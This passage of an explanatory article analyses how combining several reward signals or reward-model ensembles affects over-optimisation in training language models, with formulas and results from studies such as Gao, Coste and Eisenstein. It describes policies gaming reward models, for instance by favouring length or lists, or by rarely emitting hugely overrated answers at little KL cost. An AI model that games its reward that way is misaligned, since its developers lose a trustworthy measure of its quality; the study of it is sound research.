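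Format and length are also easier to learn, so the policy soon produces mostly short, tidy answers. Correct answers become rare in each group, so training has few examples with which to reinforce them. Between steps 35 and 40, the average combined score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score was a bad proxy in the sense of Goodhart's law, even though each part measured what it was meant to.

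The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It raises the weight of a signal whose average is low compared with the others, whose scores vary widely, or which has stopped improving. With $\mu_i$ for a signal's running average, $\bar\mu$ for the average over all signals, $\sigma_i$ for its variability and $\Delta_i$ for its recent change, the priority of signal $i$ is

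$$U_i = \ln\left(1 + e^{k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\right)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\ln\left(1 + e^{-k_p\Delta_i}\right)$$

Here $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each adjustment, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. AMRP then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length average 0.9. With the default $k_s = 5$, and ignoring the adjustments for variability and progress, accuracy gets a weight of 2.45 and the others get 0.27 each. The short, tidy, wrong answer now scores 0.55, and the correct but badly presented one scores 2.45.

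The results, averaged over three mathematics tests, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two signals brought accuracy only to 45.92. GDPO with equal weights raised it to 52.54, still below its level before training, and adding AMRP raised it to 57.24.

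AMRP also helped when models had to answer questions with citations. The average of correctness and citation quality rose from 51.03 to 59.13 for one model and from 59.21 to 75.56 for another. For open-ended answers scored on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the gains were only about half a point out of 100. Those criteria mostly improve together, so changing their weights makes little difference. ArmoRM supplied the scores for both training and testing here, so even the small gain may not reflect what people prefer.

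AMRP would give more weight to a signal that lags or fluctuates, even if the cause is a faulty reward model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are correct, and they have not yet tested it on many signals or on strongly conflicting ones.

### Who sets the weights

The model trained with fixed weights has an unweighted average of 75.35 across accuracy, format and length, compared with 66.75 for the AMRP model. AMRP is an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two criteria. Few people would dispute that in mathematics, but people disagree far more about how much risk is acceptable for a given gain in helpfulness.

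Every aggregation rule requires a decision of this kind. Engineers at X make it when they choose the weight of a report or a like. Designers who use log-sigmoids make it when they choose the reference answers, and those who use a constraint make it when they set the limit. If the weights are learned, whoever supplied the overall judgments makes the decision.

Those people may disagree too. Kitch and Shah examined reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, where reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and gave it an overall rating. They estimated a formula for how reviewers as a group turned the separate scores into a rating, then applied it to everyone. In a simplified model of the process, this would have changed nearly 16% of decisions on papers. The common formula makes decisions more consistent, but it also overrides legitimate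 differences between reviewers, such as one caring unusually strongly about soundness.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of answer B, like the annotators who compared a refusal with a dangerous answer. Better measurement can't settle the disagreement, because they already agree on the separate scores. Any single score has to rank one answer first, and a policy trained hard on it will give that answer almost every time, even though at least 40% of people prefer the other.

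In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose keeping several complete reward functions with different priorities. For every pair of answers, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of people who prefer it. Here, functions carrying 60% of the total weight would score B higher, and the rest would score A higher. Developers don't need to know which annotator made which choice, and Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of functions can come close to the right shares. Developers would train a separate policy on each function. They could then show people answers from several policies, let people choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

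Choosing among these uses is another decision about values. People who disagree about how much detail a recipe needs can each use the policy they like. But if A explains how to pick a neighbour's lock, the neighbour bears the risk and has no say in which policy the user chooses.

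## Why several signals can resist over-optimisation better than one

Whichever aggregation rule developers choose, they then train the policy to maximise the combined score. There are two reasons to expect this score to resist over-optimisation better than a single signal. Mistakes in different signals can partly cancel when developers average the signals, and several criteria cover more of what people care about than one does. The argument about cancelling mistakes is mathematically exact, but its usual form assumes that all the signals measure the same quality.

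### Averaging several measurements of one quality

Suppose several reward models all score answers for accuracy. Each score is the answer's true accuracy plus an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The models' errors are unrelated when $\rho = 0$ and identical when $\rho = 1$.

Averaging $J$ of these signals leaves the true accuracy unchanged, because every signal contains it. Only the error changes. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $J$ variances of $s^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the error variance of the mean:

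$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as developers add signals, while the second grows towards $\rho s^2$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, restate this as an effective number of signals, an idea that goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

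The mean of $J$ correlated signals is as precise as the mean of $J_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. $J_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signals' errors. If that correlation is 0.5, the signals are worth at most two independent ones, however many a developer trains. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a similar formula and finds that nine AI judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes.

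The formula for regressional Goodhart then gives the share of a high score that is real. If the target's variance and a single signal's error variance are both 1:

| Signals | Error variance | Effective number | Share of a high score that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Four, $\rho = 0$ | 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.925 | 1.08 | 0.52 |

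An answer that scores 4 is therefore worth 3.2 on average, instead of 2, if the score is the mean of four independent models.

### What happens as the search gets harder

Best-of-K selection illustrates the benefit of using several signals. If the target and errors follow normal distributions, the best of 1,000 answers chosen with a perfect measure has an average true value of 3.24. Choosing with one noisy signal reduces that average to 2.29. Using four signals raises it to 2.90 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.54 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

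Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that does not need normal distributions. It requires errors to be "sub-Gaussian", which means roughly that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with some variance $v$. If the signals also have no constant bias, the average amount by which the winning score overstates the winner's true quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the winner cannot be more overrated than the most overrated of the K candidates. The largest of K errors grows slowly with K because errors become much rarer as they get larger. For one signal with $v = 1$, the bound is 2.1 for ten candidates, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million.

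A second bound limits how much true quality the user loses when the system passes over the best candidate. This happens only if the winner's error exceeds the best candidate's error by at least the difference in their true quality. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which averages at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

With normal errors, $v$ is the error variance of the mean, so four independent signals halve both bounds. Dividing $v$ by four also allows $\ln K$ to be four times as large at the same bound, so the search can grow from 10 candidates scored with one signal to 10,000 scored with four independent signals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the search can grow to only about 40 candidates, and at a correlation of 0.9 to about 12.

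Some errors that all the reward models share do no harm in this setting. If every model scores all answers to medical questions one point too high, the same answer still ranks first. If every model gives an extra point for a confident tone, a worse answer can rank first. Averaging the scores removes neither error.

The bounds are harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to best-of-K because each new answer depends on how earlier ones scored. Afrin and Shihab extend them to this kind of search by assuming that, given everything that has happened so far, the reward models' errors still average zero and large errors remain just as rare. A policy that learns which phrases the reward models overrate would violate this assumption.

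### Can averaging stop the target from falling?

The bounds limit how much a score exaggerates, but they don't show that averaging prevents over-optimisation. If the errors are normal and unrelated to the target, over-optimisation doesn't occur even with a single signal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that the target rises without limit as optimisation increases if it has no maximum, the errors are independent of it, and extreme errors are rare enough.

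But the gold score did fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the reward model's errors were not independent of the target, so the answers it overrated also tended to be worse.

A single signal can fail when its error depends on true quality. In one example, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal measures very good and very bad answers perfectly, but it adds a normal error with variance 4 to answers whose true quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the signal looks unbiased. Yet the answers with the highest scores are mostly mediocre ones with large errors, because such errors are more common than excellent answers.

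Extending the example to several signals by direct calculation shows what averaging can do. The table gives the average true quality of all answers whose mean score is above a threshold:

| Signals | Mean score above 1 | Mean score above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Four, independent errors | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Sixteen, independent errors | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| Sixteen, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

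With one signal, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true quality of the selected answers by more than half, which is over-optimisation. With sixteen independent signals, stricter selection finds better answers. With four, average quality improves at first but drops back towards 1 at still higher thresholds. Five or more independent signals avoid this decline because the error variance for mediocre answers falls below 1, the variance of true quality. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25 or more, no number of signals is enough.

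Averaging can even make matters worse if the errors of all the signals depend on the target in the same way. Suppose true quality again has variance 1, and every signal overrates bad answers and underrates good ones so strongly that each score equals −0.5 times the true quality, plus independent noise with variance 1.75. An answer that scores 4 on one signal then has an expected quality of −1. An answer with a mean score of 4 across four signals has an expected quality of −2.9, because averaging removes noise that partly hid the reversal.

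Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this reversal cannot happen when target and error are jointly normal and the error has a smaller variance than the target. Stricter selection then always raises the target, however target and error are correlated. Averaging may help by bringing the error variance below that of the target. It cannot do so in the reversed example, because every signal shares the part of the error that depends on quality, and that part has a variance of 2.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same target as a topic for future work, so their results do not establish that an ensemble would succeed.

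### When the signals measure different qualities

Helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness are different qualities, so averaging signals for them combines different true values as well as different errors. Suppose the target is the equal-weighted mean of $J$ criteria, where each criterion's true values have variance $t^2$ and the true values of any two criteria have correlation $r$. As before, the errors have variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and are independent of the true values.

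The same calculation now applies twice:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{target}) = \frac{t^2\,(1 + (J-1)r)}{J} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (J-1)\rho)}{J}$$

For one signal measuring its own criterion, the ratio of true variance to error variance is $t^2/s^2$. For the mean of the signals measuring the mean of the criteria, this ratio is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + (J-1)r}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

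Averaging therefore improves the ratio only if the qualities have more in common than the errors do ($r > \rho$). This result comes from algebra rather than experiment, and it assumes equal variances and weights. In an ensemble of models, all the signals measure one quality, so $r = 1$ and the multiplier equals $J_{\text{eff}}$. Averaging can't make the ratio worse in that case, because $\rho$ is never above 1.

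Ensembles of criteria have no such guarantee. With four criteria, $r = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the ratio is multiplied by 2.5/1.3, or 1.92. This could happen if well-written answers tend to be both clear and accurate, while different raters make mostly unrelated mistakes about the two. With $r = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the ratio is multiplied by 1.6/2.5, or 0.64, as could happen if the qualities are only weakly related but a fluent style inflates all the scores.

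Conflicting criteria make $r$ negative. If four criteria have an average correlation of −0.2 and independent errors, the multiplier is 0.4. Gains on one criterion largely offset losses on others, so the candidates' true totals are close together and small errors can determine which candidate wins.

Developers can't find $r$ and $\rho$ by checking how strongly the signals correlate. If true values and errors have equal variances, the correlation between two signals is $(r + \rho)/2$. A correlation of 0.3 could mean $r = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, in which case averaging four signals nearly doubles the ratio, or $r = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, where averaging halves it. The correlation of 0.943 between Nvidia's ratings of helpfulness and correctness is ambiguous for the same reason.

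A developer also has less freedom to deal with an unreliable signal when the signals measure different criteria. If the harmlessness signal is the least reliable, giving it less weight reduces the noise but also makes harm count for less. The developer doesn't face this trade-off with five reward models that all measure accuracy, because giving less weight to the worst one doesn't change what the developer is aiming for.

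### Coverage, a separate benefit

Combining criteria can be worthwhile even when averaging does nothing to reduce the share of error, because a single signal misses most of the target. Suppose people value four unrelated qualities equally, such as accuracy, clarity, kindness and brevity, and each signal has equal true and error variance. A signal for accuracy captures half of the variation in its own scores correctly, but accuracy is only a quarter of the target. The signal's squared correlation with the target, which is the share of variation in the target that it can explain, is therefore

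$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.125$$

The mean of all four signals has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the target. The improvement comes entirely from including the three missing criteria. Averaging has not reduced the error relative to the true variation, since $r$ and $\rho$ are both zero and the multiplier is 1. Even a perfect measure of accuracy would reach only 0.25, because accuracy is only a quarter of what people want.

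Comparing a few cases separates this benefit, coverage, from the cancelling of errors:

| True correlation $r$ | Error correlation $\rho$ | Multiplier for the ratio | One signal's squared correlation with the target | The mean's squared correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

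In the last row, the combined score contains proportionally more error than a single signal, but it still tracks the target almost twice as well. The extra signals can therefore still be worth using when $r$ doesn't exceed $\rho$, though the reason is then their coverage rather than the cancelling of errors.

Coverage also addresses a kind of over-optimisation that occurs without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimises only some of the attributes people care about in a world with limited resources. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that it optimises.

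One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention is represented by a rule that the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

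Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its score, total value rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. At the highest possible score, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and total value is 14.1. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

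Adding criteria would prevent this, but measuring revenue and engagement quality more accurately would not. With the same limit on resources, a system that fully optimises one attribute reaches a total of 10, compared with 14.1 for two attributes, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four.

Coverage helps only with the criteria that designers remember to include. If the score includes three of the four, the fourth still falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed and incomplete list eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Raising any attribute must eventually stop being worth what is given up for it, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to cause that much harm. Community well-being, for example, could fall well below zero if a recommender can make a community much worse than having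 no community at all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the list of attributes in the score as circumstances change. At each step, the designer includes the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, revenue and engagement quality belong in the score at first because they start so low. Once all four attributes reach 5, further gains in those two no longer justify the resources they use, and the designer should stop or change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to respond between steps.

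### When extreme errors are too common

The best-of-K bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Averaging gives much less protection when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function, because a single enormous error can then dominate the mean.

Suppose one signal's errors average zero, and the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is about $1/x^3$ when $x$ is large. The signal then overrates about one answer in 1,000 by more than 10. For the mean of four independent signals to be that far off, one of them usually has to overrate the answer by about 40. The chance of this is about 1 in 64,000 for each signal, or about 1 in 16,000 that any of the four does it. Averaging therefore makes the mistake 16 times rarer, but a search through 16 times as many candidates will find it again.

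The gain is far larger when errors are normally distributed. An error of three standard deviations occurs about once in 740 answers for a single signal, and an error of the same size occurs about once in a billion for the mean of four.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that, for one heavy-tailed (power-law) error and a target with a fixed range, selection can become counter-productive once the share of candidates kept falls below the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. At a correlation of 0.9 between score and target, safe selection would mean keeping at least the top 49%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. An ensemble with independent errors would need thousands of signals to reach that correlation if each signal's error had the same variance as the target. This probably overstates the number needed,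 since the mean of many heavy-tailed errors is closer to normal outside its far tail.

A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated answer. With the $1/x^3$ tail, a policy could give answers that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 cases, the average would rise by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Almost every user would get the same answers as before, so the target would barely change.

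The outcome is worse if the largest errors occur on the worst items. *On Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but has a thicker tail for worse items. As selection becomes stricter, the expected target value of the selected items falls without limit. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect this problem.

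Limiting how high each signal can go helps more than adding signals. For example, a signal that cannot exceed 10 cannot be wrong by 40. The log-sigmoid rule sets such a limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can also discard real information, as it would for a trading system whose occasional huge profits and losses matter. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future ones might not.

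### Agreement does not rule out a shared error

A developer might hope to detect unreliable scores by checking whether the signals agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't reveal an error that all of them share. Write each score as the answer's true quality $q$ plus the signal's error $e_j$. For any amount $h$,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

The scores would therefore be the same if the true quality were higher by $h$ and every error were lower by $h$. The shift $h$ can also vary from answer to answer, as long as it averages zero.

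Suppose four signals give an answer scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8. The answer's true value may be 7.5, with each signal wrong by half a point, or 4.5, with each signal overrating it by 2.5 or 3.5 points. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so nobody can determine from the scores alone which is true.

Disagreement can even give false reassurance. If the signals have the same constant bias, or none, the expected variance of their scores around their mean is

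$$s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

For four signals with $s^2 = 1$, this is 0.75 when the errors are independent, 0.375 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.075 when it is 0.9. The signals therefore agree most closely when averaging them helps least. Disagreement is even harder to interpret when the signals measure different criteria, because they can then differ without any of them being wrong.

Finding an error that all the signals share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program's check of a calculation. This outside measure needs to be accurate, because random noise in it looks exactly like a shared error. If a checker marks a good answer too low, all the signals appear to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside measure can correct for this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two similar language models would be a poor choice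 for these measures, since they may well make the same mistakes. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* warns that human raters can be biased too.

### Which kinds of Goodhart's law averaging weakens

Averaging works best against regressional Goodhart because that is the variant the variance formula describes. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores for the luck they probably contain. But if every candidate's scores are equally noisy, discounting them all in the same way doesn't change the candidates' order. Averaging independent signals can change the order and put a better candidate first.

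An ensemble helps against extremal Goodhart if its signals fail on different kinds of output. A helpfulness model may overrate extremely long answers while a clarity model gives them low scores. But if neither model was trained on such answers, both may err in the same direction, and the correlation between their errors on ordinary answers will be a poor guide to how they err on these.

Causal Goodhart easily produces errors that several reward models share. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selection then favours longer answers that are no more informative. Reward models for usefulness, accuracy and clarity could all learn this from the same training answers. Averaging their scores would then keep the preference for length, but a signal that penalises unnecessary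 length could offset it.

The assumption that errors are independent is least likely to hold under adversarial Goodhart. A publisher who wants a post to rank higher looks for whatever the signals overrate, rather than drawing candidates at random. Using several signals makes this harder if each requires a different trick, such as a provocative headline to raise predicted replies and invented sources to raise predicted accuracy, but it helps little if one trick, such as a confident tone, raises every score. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture deliberate manipulation by a policy, because their models were not capable enough, and they advise caution about applying their results to systems capable of it.

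## What experiments with reward ensembles have found

How much an ensemble helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated, which has to be measured because it can't be derived algebraically. Researchers have measured this correlation, directly or indirectly, mostly in ensembles of models that are all meant to measure the same quality. Far fewer experiments have combined signals for different qualities.

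### The curves without an ensemble

Most of this work builds on the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised against one reward model at a time, so they tested neither kind of ensemble. Later researchers have used their curves as a baseline for ensembles.

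The curves have simple shapes. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-K, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

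Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the result of a later search of 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size, so a larger model mainly reduced the decline.

A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Only two sizes were compared, but the larger policy showed no sign of exploiting the reward model more.

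Instead of using an ensemble, developers can collect new labels during training. If they retrain the reward model on these labels so that training has $k$ equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curves but did not test it.

### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the effect with an equally clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has an independent gold score from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, the average gain of any policy at distance $d$ is at most

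$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d^2,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The $d^2$ term limits how much a policy can gain without moving away from its starting point. The other term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The largest of many normal draws grows very slowly as the number of draws increases.

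If $p$ is 0.01, the gain cannot exceed 3.26 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons or 4.45 with a million, so a hundred times as many labels raise the limit by 37%. The formula also gives a point at which to stop optimising, where its two terms are equal. That point is 5.3 nats of divergence for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 550 answers and the best of 54,000. Optimising further cannot raise the limit and risks lowering the gold score.

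Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. They then tried best-of-K on 128 new prompts, with K up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any K. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

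The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels, so that about a third disagreed with the gold model's ranking, the fit of their formula fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\ln M$ fit slightly better for the smallest model. They also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts. They found the best K using the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have.

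Aouad and colleagues did not test ensembles, but their upper limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons. In their mathematical model, five reward models trained on the same labels can therefore bring a policy closer to the limit but cannot raise it. Real reward models also contain information from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. This information may differ between ensemble members with different pretraining, which the mathematical model leaves out.

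### Five reward models trained on the same labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in language models. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five reward models on these labels, all from the same pretrained model, which takes less compute than pretraining each one separately. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

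They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. The variance penalty lowers the score of an answer on which the models disagree. Three invented answers show how the rules differ, with a multiple of 0.5:

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
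| 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 from all five, although the answer deserves 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because of one very high score, while the minimum and the variance penalty reverse that order. All three rules rank the third answer highest because the five models overrate it equally.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-K with up to 12,500 candidates. With accurate labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree, the improvement rose to as much as 75%. With these labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

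The ensembles worked less well with reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for KL divergence, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the final gold score was much lower.

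The disagreement between the five models helps explain these results. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the models' mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, evidently because the policy was producing more answers that some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three in the noisy experiments, but five models did about as well as four in most cases. The ensembles still improved results when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy's 1.4 billion, so the benefit was not limited to very weak reward models.

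The mislabelling was random, which makes this a favourable test for the ensemble. Human mistakes are often systematic, and all five models would learn the same bias from the same labels. Coste and colleagues also call for tests on other datasets and larger language models.

Their two cautious rules do not carry over directly to an ensemble of criteria, whose signals can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 on both. The first is at least as good on each criterion, yet subtracting 1.5 times the variance from the mean gives it 1.5 and the second answer 2. The first answer ranks lower because the penalty counts a real difference between two qualities as uncertainty about one.

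### Changing the pretraining as well

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained model would make similar mistakes. To check this, they pretrained a language model with five different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models per size.

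Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other, from Anthropic's data, for helpful replies. The third used models that judge whether a news summary is faithful to its article. These models were trained on a dataset about whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed almost identically. For the largest models, accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when they had to choose among many candidates. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. When choosing from 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same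 one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining.

Models that share their pretraining therefore overlook some of each other's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built one kind of ensemble from five models that differed only in fine-tuning and another from five that also differed in pretraining. A larger reward model, trained on the same human labels, then judged how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy. With the largest models and the mean score, the results were:

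| Scored by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge had been trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it might have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those labels. Both kinds of ensemble again did better than a single model. Ensembles with different pretraining did significantly better than the other kind on summaries but not on helpful replies. PaLM 2's ratings also showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's had, which suggests that a judge trained on the same labels can make a policy look better than it is.

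Reinforcement learning shows most clearly what the ensembles could and could not do. For the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, the larger judge gave these average scores as Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Five, different fine-tuning | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
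| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The single reward model was already doing worse at 0.05. The ensemble of models fine-tuned differently held up at 0.05 but collapsed at 0.025. The ensemble of models pretrained differently reached the highest score and declined much less at 0.025. With larger reward models, the decline was rarer, and this judge's scores showed none for the ensemble with different pretraining.

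Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did at least as well as the other rules, and that the minimum did worse overall. Coste and colleagues had found the opposite with noisy labels. The number of candidates may explain part of the difference, since a cautious rule helps less when a system picks the best of 64 candidates than when it picks the best of 12,500. Random mislabelling may also produce more of the isolated high scores that the minimum protects against.

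Pretraining five language models costs far more than fine-tuning one model five times. Developers who cannot afford the pretraining could use existing models from different families, but it is unclear how much those models' errors differ.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' answers with the human-labelled ones and identified five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent.

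In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the labelled data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Training against three of the five individual reward models gave roughly the same result. People had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models must have learned one indirectly.

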